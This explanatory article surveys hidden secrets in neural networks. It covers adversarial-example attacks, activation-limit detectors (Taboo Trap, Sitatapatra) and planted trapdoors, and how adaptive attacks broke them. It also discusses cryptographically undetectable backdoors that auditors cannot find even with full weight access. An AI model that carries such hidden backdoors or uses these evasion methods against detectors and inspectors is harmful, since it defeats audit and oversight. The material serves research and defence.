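# Taboo traps, trapdoors and obfuscation: hiding secrets inside a neural network

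## What a hidden secret is, and who can look inside the model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called its weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them example by example until the program gives good answers. Nobody can tell from reading the weights what the program will do on every possible input. Whoever trains a network can therefore hide a behaviour in it that stays dormant in ordinary use and appears only on special inputs, and can keep those inputs secret.

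People hide secrets in neural networks for opposite reasons. A defender may plant a tripwire that raises an alarm when someone manipulates the network's inputs. A dishonest trainer may plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with secret knowledge change the network's output. Either way, it matters what other people can find out by using the network or reading all its weights.

### A small classifier and how to fool it

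LeNet5 is a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and its output is a score for each of the ten digits. Between input and output is a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums (often one that replaces negative values with zero). These intermediate results, called activations, change with every image, while the weights stay the same. *The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of LeNet5 that has about 431,000 parameters, nearly all of them weights, and classifies 99.17% of digits correctly.

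Training starts from random weights. For each labelled image, the procedure computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right digit a low score. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight alone changed slightly. It shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many thousands of times.

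The same calculation is useful to an attacker. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and you have a list of which pixels to lighten and which to darken in order to make the network do worse. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of this kind:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss, and ε the amount by which each pixel changes. The result x′ is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Shumailov and colleagues ran this attack on a LeNet5 trained with their own defence. Accuracy fell from 99% on clean images to 64% at ε = 0.04 and 5% at ε = 0.1. Pixel values conventionally run from 0 to 1, so a person can still easily read the digits after these changes.

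The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as widespread across architectures and applications, not just in digit recognition, and traces them back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. It also describes many published defences that failed against attacks designed with those defences in mind. This is partly why a defence that contains a secret is appealing.

### Black box, grey box, white box

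The attack above needs gradients, and computing them exactly requires the model's weights, which many attackers do not have. Someone with black-box access can only run the model on chosen inputs and see its outputs. Someone with white-box access has the model's full description, including its architecture and all its weights, and can therefore compute any activation or gradient. Grey-box access is anything in between, so the term needs defining whenever it is used. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Shumailov and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows that a defence is present but not which secret it uses.

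Black-box access is still enough to attack a model. An attacker can estimate gradients from repeated queries, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to NIST. The attacker can also train a substitute network, build adversarial examples against it, and try them on the real target, where they often work too.

Inspectors, too, can have black-box, grey-box or white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists what an auditor can do at each level. Test sets and hand-made attacks need only queries, while gradient-based attacks, study of the internal mechanism and further training need more access. The paper treats training data, source code and documentation as a separate category called "outside-the-box" access, whereas NIST counts training data as part of what a white-box attacker knows.

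Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AI companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, the lowest level. How much this restriction matters depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks as simulated auditors and varied what each could see. For detecting lies by language models, the first step inside the network was crucial and deeper layers added little. For measuring unfairness between two groups, extra queries and a larger auditing network mattered more than access did. Neither task involved a secret that someone had hidden using cryptographic methods. For such secrets, even complete access may not be enough.

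The term "white-box" refers to different people's access in two areas of research. In work on adversarial examples, it refers to the attacker's access, so a white-box attack on LeNet5 is one by an attacker who has read the weights. In work on undetectable backdoors, it refers to the inspector's access, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out in a footnote. A white-box undetectable backdoor is one that a customer cannot detect even after reading the weights. The attacker already knows the weights in this case, having built the network.

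### Whose secret it is

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the dishonest trainer with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key, and can sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few low-order digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan. The altered application is an adversarial example, but making one requires the key, whereas anyone with enough access can look for naturally occurring ones.

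The defender's secrets protect against people who tamper with inputs. One is a taboo, an internal behaviour that the defender trains the network to avoid on normal inputs, so it raises an alarm if it occurs. Another is a trapdoor, a weakness that the defender plants as bait.

| Secret | Who knows it | Who must not find it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of taboo | The defender | Attackers who craft adversarial examples | Fixes which internal behaviours raise the alarm |
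| Trapdoor | The defender | The same attackers | Draws them towards inputs that the defender can recognise |
| Backdoor key | The dishonest trainer and any buyers | The customer and any inspector | Makes it possible to alter an input so that the model gives a chosen output |

The same mechanism can be used for attack or defence. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) examines one backdoor design for image classifiers in both roles. A defender can announce that the network contains a tripwire, as long as nobody learns which one, whereas a dishonest trainer has to hide that there is any secret.

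### A secret key and a secret design

A defender who publishes the method and keeps only one value secret is following Kerckhoffs' principle. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers, the second of which was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public.

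A key is a secret value on which a method's security depends while the method is public. If a key leaks, its owner can pick a new one, and installations with other keys are unaffected. A secret design is the same in every installation, many people have to know it, anyone who takes a device apart may learn it, and replacing it means inventing another. Keeping a design secret also shields it from criticism. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point in 1975 under the name "open design", in a passage that Shostack + Friends' *Friday Star Wars* (2005) quotes. They argued that if the protection depends on the key, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it.

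Shumailov and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs and present their taboos as keys. They suggest that a vendor could give its mass-market and industrial products different taboos, so that adversarial examples developed against the mass-market product would fail on the industrial one.

The analogy is imperfect because a cipher machine and its key are separate, so an enemy can capture one without the other. Training a taboo into a model lets the key shape the weights, and an attacker who captures the weights may be able to work out the key from them. Changing the key is also harder, since it takes a new training run. Anyone who claims that the key is secret therefore has to show that the weights don't reveal it.

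### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues made such claims exact for backdoors by using a standard method from cryptography, which can be pictured as a guessing game. A referee tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the referee trains a network honestly, and if it lands tails, the referee follows the dishonest trainer's procedure, which plants a backdoor. The inspector then receives the network, either as a box to query or as a complete description, and guesses whether it was trained honestly.

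Blind guessing wins half the time, and the inspector's advantage is their chance of winning minus one half. An inspector who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.25. One who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of only 0.01, but that is still a real ability. Over 10,000 rounds with fresh networks, this inspector wins about 5,100, which is two standard deviations above the 5,000 expected from guessing. An advantage of a generally takes about 1/a² rounds to show up this clearly, so an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰, roughly one in a trillion, takes about 10²⁴ rounds.

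A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no inspector who works in polynomial time has more than a negligible advantage. "Polynomial" and "negligible" are both relative to a number n, the security parameter, which the designer picks. You can think of n as the length of the key.

- Polynomial time means at most about nᶜ steps, for some fixed c. If n is 256, then n³ is about 17 million steps, which a laptop finishes almost at once. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys of that length would take about 10⁷⁷ steps, and no computer will ever do that.
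- Negligible means smaller than 1/nᶜ for every c, once n is large enough. The quantity 2⁻ⁿ qualifies. The quantity 1/n¹⁰ does not, even though it is already down to 10⁻³⁰ when n is 1,000.

Goldwasser and colleagues write the condition slightly differently. They compare the probability that a test A outputs 1 on an honest model h with the probability that it does so on a backdoored model h̃, and require

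|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1)),

where the right-hand side is shorthand for "negligible". The left-hand side is twice the advantage over one half, so the two versions agree. When no polynomial-time test can do better than this, the two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable. The definition concerns what happens as n grows, so it gives no number for a network of one particular size; for that, somebody has to estimate how long the best known attack would take.

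Every known proof that a fast inspector cannot exist rests on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that no polynomial-time algorithm solves some particular problem. If a fast inspector could win the game noticeably more than half the time, it could be used to build a fast algorithm for that problem. So if the problem is hard, no such inspector exists. For backdoors that withstand querying, Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. For backdoors that withstand a reading of the weights, one of their constructions assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A fast algorithm for those problems would void the guarantee, though it wouldn't necessarily make the backdoor easy to find.

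*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoored models whose probability distribution is nearly the same as that of honest ones, so even an observer with unlimited computing time can do only slightly better than guessing at telling them apart.

### Four senses of "hidden"

People call a secret hidden in at least four senses, and a construction can have one of these properties while lacking another.

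A secret can be hard to find by querying the model. Goldwasser and colleagues hide one by adding a check to the network for a valid digital signature in the input. Nobody can forge the signature without the key, so an inspector can send queries for years without passing the check. The check is still in the weights, however, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that white-box inspection finds it easily.

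Hiding a secret from someone who can read the weights is harder, because that person can also run all the queries. Goldwasser and colleagues did it for some simple networks by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built one of these backdoors with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests found no difference from clean models. This suggests the code works, but it covers only the tests they ran, while the proof of undetectability covers every fast test. Other researchers have tried program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it computes the same function while its code reveals as little as possible.

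A separate question is whether someone can use the secret without being given the key. Adding the key to an input triggers the backdoor that Collins and colleagues built, so anyone who obtains a single input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. With the signature backdoor, someone who holds all the weights and has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability.

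Goldwasser and colleagues proved that one can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size, so that it computes the same function but further gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss. Training such a network further therefore can't remove a backdoor, but a customer can try other methods. If they spot a signature check in the weights, they can try to cut it out. They can also, without finding anything, average the network's answers over noisy copies of each input, which stops a trigger from working if the trigger is small compared with the noise. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Or Zamir, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, compares cleaning a network without looking for a backdoor to using hand sanitizer, which works whether or not you know that your hands are dirty.

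## Taboo traps: secret limits on a network's activations

A taboo trap forbids a network's activations from exceeding secret limits. Ilia Shumailov, Yiren Zhao, Robert Mullins and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge published the idea in 2018 and revised their paper in 2019. They retrain a network until ordinary images keep its activations within the limits, then treat any image that pushes an activation past its limit as a probable adversarial example.

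Ross Anderson, a security engineer, later explained the name by comparing the network to a child whose parents have taught it good manners. Soon after starting school, the child comes home with shocking new words. The parents don't know what happened at school, but they know the child has come under some outside influence.

An alarm is useful even if it can't restore the right answer. In *Security Engineering*, Anderson suggests that a car that detects an attack on its vision system could switch to a cautious "limp-home" mode, or stop and wait for a human driver.

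### Setting the trap

Shumailov and colleagues build the trap in four steps.

1. Profile the network. Run all N training images through it and record m(i, l), the largest activation that image i produces in layer l.
2. Set a threshold αₗ for each layer, at some percentile of the recorded values: αₗ = Percentileₙ(m(1, l), …, m(N, l)).
3. Retrain the network with a penalty on activations that reach their layer's threshold.
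4. Deploy the network, check every activation against its threshold, and raise the alarm if any is too large.

The loss for retraining on a batch of B images is

L = L₀ + λ · Σᵢ f(Aᵢ), with i running from 1 to B.

L₀ is the ordinary classification loss, Aᵢ is all the activations that image i produces, and f is the "transform function", which here counts the activations at or above their thresholds. The number λ sets how much violations count relative to wrong answers. Shumailov and colleagues keep retraining until no test image sets off the alarm. Whenever the loss stops falling, they raise λ and take smaller training steps.

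Here is an invented example. Ten training images produce these largest activations in one layer:

2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.7, 4.4, 6.8

The defender chooses the 90th percentile, which falls midway between the last two values, at 5.6. Only the tenth image breaks this taboo. Suppose three of its activations exceed the limit, at 6.8, 6.1 and 5.7. Retraining shifts the weights until this image also stays below 5.6 and the network still classifies it correctly. Later, someone shows the deployed network an altered image that produces an activation of 7.3 in this layer, which sets off the alarm. If the altered image's highest activation in this layer had been 5.1, the layer would have raised no alarm, even if the network had given the wrong label.

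A lower percentile gives a stricter taboo. At the 10th percentile the threshold would be 2.25, and nine of the ten images would exceed it at first, so retraining would have to shrink activations almost everywhere. The paper's main experiments seem to use what it calls the "maximum 1st percentile", which could mean either a very strict threshold near the bottom of the recorded values or a loose one that only the top 1% exceed.

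### Errors in the published formulas

The detection rule, as printed, raises the alarm if f(A) ≥ 0. But f counts violations, so it is never negative, and every image would set off the alarm, even a clean one with no violations. The surrounding text describes an alarm that goes off when any activation exceeds its threshold, so the rule should presumably read f(A) > 0.

A more serious problem is that the penalty gives gradient descent no information about how to reduce the violations. Each activation adds 1 to the count if it reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. In the example above, the tenth image has a penalty of 3. If a small change to the weights lowers its largest activation from 6.8 to 6.7, the penalty is still 3. The gradient of such a step function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist.

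A penalty on the total amount by which activations exceed the limit would work. The three activations exceed 5.6 by 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1, a total of 1.8, and the same small change to the weights reduces this to 1.7. The code probably used a penalty of this kind, since the retrained networks' activations do stay within their limits. A follow-up paper by the same group, described below, gives one with a usable gradient.

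### What the alarm caught

Shumailov and colleagues tested the digit reader LeNet5 and two networks that classify CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. M-CifarNet has 1.3 million parameters and 89.48% accuracy, and the larger ResNet18 has 93.83% accuracy. They report false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images for all three networks. However, a row labelled "Baseline" in their results lists 2% for correctly classified images, which contradicts this if the row refers to clean images. They also used the test images to decide when to stop retraining, and the paper doesn't mention a separate set for measuring false alarms, so the true rate could be higher.

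They used three standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of the same kind. DeepFool repeatedly estimates the nearest boundary between two classes and moves the image just across it, usually with a very small change.

On ResNet18 the alarm caught 92% of successful FGSM attacks at ε = 0.1 and 94% of successful PGD attacks, but only 5% of successful five-step DeepFool attacks. It went off for 71% of the DeepFool images that failed to fool the network.

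Detection rates alone can mislead, because an attack may be hard to detect and also rarely work. A defender cares most about images that the network gets wrong without any alarm. Their share is (1 − accuracy) × (1 − detection rate), and the published figures give:

| Network | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | FGSM, ε = 0.04 | FGSM, ε = 0.08 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.07 | DeepFool, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
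| LeNet5 | 9% | 26% | 24% | 11% | 37% | 86% |
| M-CifarNet | 92% | 92% | 69% | 36% | 21% | 97% |
| ResNet18 | 40% | 55% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 70% |

The alarm seems to respond mainly to large disturbances. An attacker using FGSM against ResNet18 does far better with ε = 0.04 than with 0.1. The smaller change fools the network less often, but it rarely sets off the alarm. On M-CifarNet, the smallest change tested gets through 92% of the time.

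Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that iterative attacks such as DeepFool can break the defence, but say it is meant for attacks that take little computation and that someone could launch at scale. They regard FGSM with a large ε as the typical case, because large changes are more likely to work on networks other than the one the attacker studied. This is a reasonable aim for a cheap device. But FGSM takes a single step at any ε, so an attacker with access to the target has no reason to choose one that sets off the alarm.

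### Cost

The main advantage of the Taboo Trap is that it adds almost no computation. Shumailov and colleagues compared it on LeNet5 with two earlier detectors. MagNet adds a separate detector network, and SafetyNet replaces the last layers and adds a second classifier that looks for suspicious activation patterns. LeNet5 itself performs 961,000 multiply-and-add operations per image.

| Detector | FGSM caught | DeepFool caught | Extra multiply-and-add operations | Extra parameters |
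|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo Trap | 99% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| MagNet | 100% | 100% | 190,000 | 297 |
| SafetyNet, one layer | 92% | 82% | 34.81 million | 5.95 million |
| SafetyNet, three layers | 98% | 92% | 21.77 million | 4.86 million |

The zero overhead given for the Taboo Trap leaves out comparing each activation with its threshold, which takes a little computation. SafetyNet needs more than twenty times as much computation as the network it protects, too much for a battery-powered sensor. MagNet adds only 20% and catches everything in this test.

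The FGSM column is an easy test because it uses ε = 0.8, and changing every pixel by that much would wreck most images. SafetyNet had also trained on DeepFool examples. MagNet's perfect scores are weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows it is there. The paper's bibliography includes a 2017 work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who state in its title that MagNet is not robust to adversarial examples.

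### A taboo as a key

The defender can choose which activations to restrict and which values to forbid. Shumailov and colleagues use this choice, the transform function, as the key.

They trained LeNet5 with three different taboos, each time reaching about 99% accuracy with false alarms below 1%.

| Allowed activations | FGSM, ε = 0.4 | PGD, ε = 0.07 | DeepFool, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a profiled threshold, in all layers | 94% | 94% | 1% |
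| Up to 1, in the first layer only | 97% | 92% | 12% |
| 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, in all layers | 98% | 61% | 6% |

So a network can learn quite different taboos, including one with forbidden gaps in the middle of the range, without losing accuracy. The paper also concludes that different taboos suit different attacks, but the evidence for this is thin. In the cost comparison, LeNet5 caught 14% of DeepFool attacks with what appears to be the first of these taboos, against 1% here. If two networks with the same taboo can differ by 13 percentage points, the differences in the DeepFool column may reflect different training runs.

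The experiment also didn't test whether adversarial examples made against a network with one taboo work on a network with another, which is what a key is meant to prevent.

### Sitatapatra and the transfer of attacks

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) ran that test in *Sitatapatra*. They imagine a burglar who can't experiment on the camera in a bank vault, but can buy a home camera that contains the same network and prepare an adversarial example on that. Their system, also called Sitatapatra, is meant to make attacks developed on one camera fail on the other.

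Its taboo is a polynomial. The defender picks coefficients and a limit t, computes

f(x) = aₙxⁿ + … + a₁x + a₀

for every activation x, and forbids values above t. The key consists of the degree, the coefficients and t. During training, the penalty adds up the size of f(x) over all the activations that break the taboo, so it shrinks as they shrink and gradient descent can use it. A second component, the guard, rescales groups of activations by factors that depend partly on random numbers drawn from the key. It is there to make the gradients of differently keyed networks point in different directions. The two components together add between 0.6% and 7.5% to the computation.

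The researchers then attacked a source network that had one key and tried the resulting images on a target network that had another. For ResNet18, 50 steps of PGD cut accuracy to 7% on the source network and 61% on the target, whose detector flagged only 0.3% of the images. The paper claims above 95% detection of all adversarial examples on ResNet18, but the results support this only for the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method that here made changes about ten times as large as PGD's. The detection rate for DeepFool was 7 or 8%.

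It is hard to tell how much of the resistance comes from the keys. Attacks often fail to transfer between ordinary networks too, and the paper measured this with pairs of unkeyed networks that started training from different random weights:

- On M-CifarNet, DeepFool images made for one unkeyed network left the other at 27% accuracy. With keys the figure was 76%, a large improvement.
- On ResNet18, the unkeyed target kept 88% accuracy under DeepFool and the keyed one 77%. The images in the keyed test had changed about five times as much, so the comparison is not a fair one.
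- Under one setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack on ResNet18, accuracy was 15% without keys and 21% with them.

The paper also reports the same clean accuracies, to two decimal places, for the keyed and unkeyed networks. This looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how much the keys reduce accuracy.

Sitatapatra has a second use, which cryptographers call traitor tracing. If adversarial examples carry marks of the network they were built on, the vendor can work out which device the attacker took apart. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 5,000 adversarial images from networks with four different keys and tested it on 10,000 more. Its overall score was 0.72 for FGSM images, where guessing would give about 0.25, but fell to 0.40 when three kinds of attack were mixed together. In the mixed test, when it named one of the two most distinctive keys, it was right 81% of the time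 for one and 85% for the other, but it recognised fewer than a third of the images from those networks.

### How many keys are there?

In theory, a defender has endless taboos to choose from, because they can restrict any subset of thousands of activations and set thresholds or coefficients freely. But a useful key must differ enough from the others that attacks don't transfer between them, and many keys are too similar.

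Shumailov and colleagues tested two similar keys, 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6 and 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6. Adversarial examples built against the second network worked almost equally well on the first, but not the other way round. This is less surprising given that activations in these networks are never negative, so the first key means x < 0.28 and the second x < 0.22. The key they used for the other network in their main tests, 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3, means x < 10.9. Each polynomial hides less than it seems to, because it only sets a single upper limit, and infinitely many other polynomials set the same one.

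Setting different limits in different layers would multiply the number of possible combinations. Nobody has measured how many of these are far enough apart to stop transfer, and each combination needs its own training run. Very tight limits improve detection but make training harder.

The researchers propose that a mass-market vendor have "several dozen different families" of devices, with a separate key for each bank. Sixty-four families would correspond to a six-bit key, which an attacker could search by preparing one adversarial example per family. Separate keys can still be worthwhile, because an attack that works on only one car in fifty does much less damage than one that works on all of them. Makers of pay-TV smartcards have used the same approach. But it only limits the damage from a successful attack, whereas a cryptographic key is supposed to prevent the attack.

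### Can an attacker learn the taboo?

Sitatapatra claims only that adversarial examples built against one protected network won't work on networks with other keys. It accepts that someone who can observe a network's inputs and outputs can build adversarial examples against it, so it doesn't promise to protect a captured device. The original Taboo Trap paper went further and suggested that changing keys might extend the defence to attackers with white-box access.

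The device must store the thresholds to compare activations with them, so an attacker who can read its whole memory can read the thresholds. If the vendor keeps them in a protected chip and the attacker gets only the weights, the attacker can still run a few thousand ordinary images through the network and record the largest activation in each layer. The defender has trained the network so that ordinary images almost never set off the alarm, so activations within their usual range are almost certainly allowed. In the earlier example, the attacker might find that ordinary images peak at 5.4 and aim to stay below that, without learning that the limit is 5.6. For a taboo with gaps in the middle, a histogram of activations would show where few or no values fall.

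An adaptive attack can use this information by adding the defender's penalty to its own objective. It looks for a small change to the image that maximises

L(x′, y) − c · Σ max(0, a − mₗ),

where L is the loss for the correct label y, the sum runs over all the activations a, mₗ is the largest value that ordinary images produced in that activation's layer, and c sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding the alarm. All of this has a gradient, so the usual step-by-step methods apply.

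An attacker with only black-box access can't measure activations, but may not need to. If the device visibly reacts to an alarm, the attacker can treat each alarm as a failed attempt and keep searching for an image that gets the wrong label without raising one. Estimating gradients from queries is also practical against these networks. In the Sitatapatra experiments, 50-step PGD cut the attacked ResNet18's accuracy to 8.2% with estimated gradients and 7.4% with exact ones. A vendor could make such searches harder by hiding the alarm, or by locking the device after a few alarms.

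Neither paper tried an adaptive attack. All the attacks used existing methods designed only to produce a wrong label, not to avoid the alarm. Tight enough limits might leave no room for adversarial examples, but only an experiment could settle this. The DeepFool results suggest there is plenty of room, since 95% of the successful attacks on ResNet18 stayed within the limits even though DeepFool wasn't designed to keep them there.

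No attack aimed specifically at the Taboo Trap seems to have been published, so the best evidence comes from similar detectors. In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Anderson and Shumailov conclude from the first round of attacks and defences that detecting attacks is generally much easier than building models that resist them. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, because adaptive attacks later broke most of the detection methods.

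One of those attacks resembles the kind a taboo trap would face. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* describes a way to make a batch of adversarial examples whose activations have nearly the same statistics as those of natural images, in all layers at once. The method defeated five published detectors, not including the Taboo Trap. Targeting a single layer wasn't enough, because a detector on another layer could still catch the examples. A taboo on many layers would therefore be harder to evade than a taboo on one, but this attack already handles many layers.

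Shumailov later co-authored *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 recent defences for language models against adaptive attacks adjusted to each defence. The attacks got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most. By that standard, the tests of the Taboo Trap measured how well it works against attackers who don't know it is there.

### A guarantee in place of a secret

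The four Cambridge researchers later developed the Certifiable Taboo Trap, presented in *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020). This version can guarantee that it detects adversarial inputs of certain sizes, where size means the largest change to any single pixel (ε in the fast gradient sign method).

A guarantee of this kind covers every possible alteration of the stated size, which an experiment with three attacks can't establish. Because it covers them all, it doesn't depend on a secret key and holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the thresholds and the method.

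The guarantee is also narrow. It covers only detection, so the defender still doesn't learn the right label. It doesn't cover alterations outside the stated sizes, such as a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. And it assumes that the images the network processes in use come from the same distribution as its training images. A network trained on images taken in clear weather and then used in fog would violate that assumption even without an attacker.

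Both versions of the trap also require the defender to control training. Anderson (2021), in *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, warns that an alarm built in at training time doesn't help if the adversary can access the training pipeline. Such tampering can be subtle. His group found that an attacker can damage a model just by choosing the order of its training data, without altering any images or labels.

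## Trapdoors: planted weaknesses that lure attackers

A trapdoor is a weakness that a defender deliberately trains into a neural network, hoping attackers will find it before any other. The defender knows in advance what the network's activations look like when someone exploits the weakness, and raises an alarm when those activations appear. The idea comes from network security, where a honeypot is a decoy machine that no legitimate user needs, so anyone who connects to it is probably an intruder.

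Shan, Wenger and colleagues applied this to image classifiers in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020), first circulated in 2019. They suspected that nobody could in practice stop attackers from finding adversarial examples, so they tried to influence which ones attackers find.

### Planting the shortcut

Suppose a face recognition system opens a door for one employee, and the defender expects attackers to alter their own photographs until the network labels the photographs with that employee's name. To protect this label, the defender chooses a faint pattern, the trapdoor, and trains the network to give the label to any image that contains the pattern.

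To add the pattern, the defender blends it into each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

Here x is the pixel's original value, δ is the pattern's value at that point, and m sets how far the pattern overwrites the image. Shan and colleagues mostly used m = 0.1 inside the pattern and 0 everywhere else. If a pixel has brightness 200 (on a scale from 0 to 255) and the pattern's value is 40, the new brightness is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 40 = 184. To protect a single label, they put a 6 × 6 pixel square in the bottom right corner. To protect every label, they gave each one its own five smaller squares, scattered at random and filled with random values.

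Training then minimises

L(x, y) + λ · L(x′, t),

where L is the classification loss, y is the image's correct label, t is the protected label and λ sets how much the trapdoor counts. The first term teaches the network its ordinary task, and the second teaches it to answer t whenever it sees the pattern. After training, the patterns worked on at least 97% of images. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point at most, even in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels and a trapdoor for each. Training took up to 50% longer.

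### The signature and the alarm

The defender next runs many images containing the pattern through the network and records their activations just before the output layer. The average of these lists of numbers is the trapdoor's signature, S. When a new image arrives and the network gives it the protected label, the detector compares the image's activations g with the signature by computing their cosine similarity:

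cos(g, S) = (g · S) / (|g| |S|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector raises the alarm if the result is above a threshold φ.

In an invented example, a network has only four activations. Two images with the pattern produce (5, 2, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 0, 0), so the signature is (4, 3, 0, 0), which has length 5. A clean image produces (1, 1, 4, 0), and its similarity to the signature is (4 + 3) / (5 × 4.24) = 0.33. An adversarial example that has fallen into the trap produces (5, 3, 1, 0), and its similarity is 29 / (5 × 5.92) = 0.98. If 95% of clean images score below 0.6, the defender can set φ to 0.6 and accept false alarms on the other 5%.

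### Why an attacker should fall in

An attacker who wants the model to output the protected label usually starts from some image and changes it step by step to reduce the loss for that label. The model has been trained so that adding the pattern, which is a small change, gives almost any image the protected label. The loss is therefore very low near images that contain the pattern, and a search that follows the gradient downhill should tend to end up there. If it does, the resulting image will produce activations like the signature.

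This argument assumes that the planted shortcut is the easiest route to the label and that the attacker doesn't steer away from it. Shan and colleagues support it with two theorems, which show that an altered image will probably get the protected label if its activations are very similar to those of a trapdoored image. But a defender needs the converse, that an altered image which gets the label will have such activations. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't prove that attackers always follow the trapdoor, and they rely on experiments for that.

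### Detection rates

Shan and colleagues tested trapdoors on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), the CIFAR10 photographs, and faces from YouTube videos. They used six attacks. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) appeared in the taboo trap experiments as well. Elastic Net is a variant of CW, BPDA gets round parts of a network that have no useful gradient by substituting an approximation, and SPSA does without gradients and tries small random steps. With every label protected and false alarms on 5% of clean images, the detector caught:

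| Attack | Digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 96.8% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Elastic Net | 98.6% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| PGD | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| BPDA | 100% | 97.6% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| SPSA | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 96.3% |
| FGSM | 94.1% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 94.8% |

Trapdoors lure attackers who don't know about them. When Shan and colleagues ran the same attacks on a network without trapdoors, the activations of adversarial and clean images showed no such difference in similarity to the signature. Setting the CW attack to produce more confident wrong answers raised the detection rate to 100%, presumably because such attacks follow the strongest shortcut.

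A false alarm rate of 5% is high for many uses, though. If ten images in 10,000 are attacks, the detector will catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 500 normal images. At a false alarm rate of 2%, it still caught at least 88% of attacks.

### Finding the trapdoor doesn't remove the defence

Shan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could remove the trapdoors, given white-box access to the network but not to the detector or the training data.

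Methods for finding backdoors generally look for a label that behaves differently from the others. One of them, Neural Cleanse, found nothing when every label had a trapdoor. An attacker who already knew the exact trapdoor pattern could train it out of a copy of the network and build adversarial examples on that copy, where the detector missed most of them. But these examples fooled the original network, the attacker's real target, less than 7% of the time. Even examples built on the network from before the defender added the trapdoors fooled the target at most 3% of the time.

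These results show that the defence could still work after attackers discover its secret, at least against those who respond by trying to remove the trapdoor. Attackers can also leave the trapdoor in place and build attacks that avoid it.

### Carlini's test

Nicholas Carlini, then at Google Brain, got early access to the code and attacked the original version of the defence. Detectors are usually measured by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attack they had tried, even when they allowed that attack to make changes 6.3 times as large.

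Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46 with a first attack and 0.02 with a second, keeping each pixel's change within the original limit. The detector caught none of the attacks when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 10% of clean images. The work took two and a half hours from the first look at the code.

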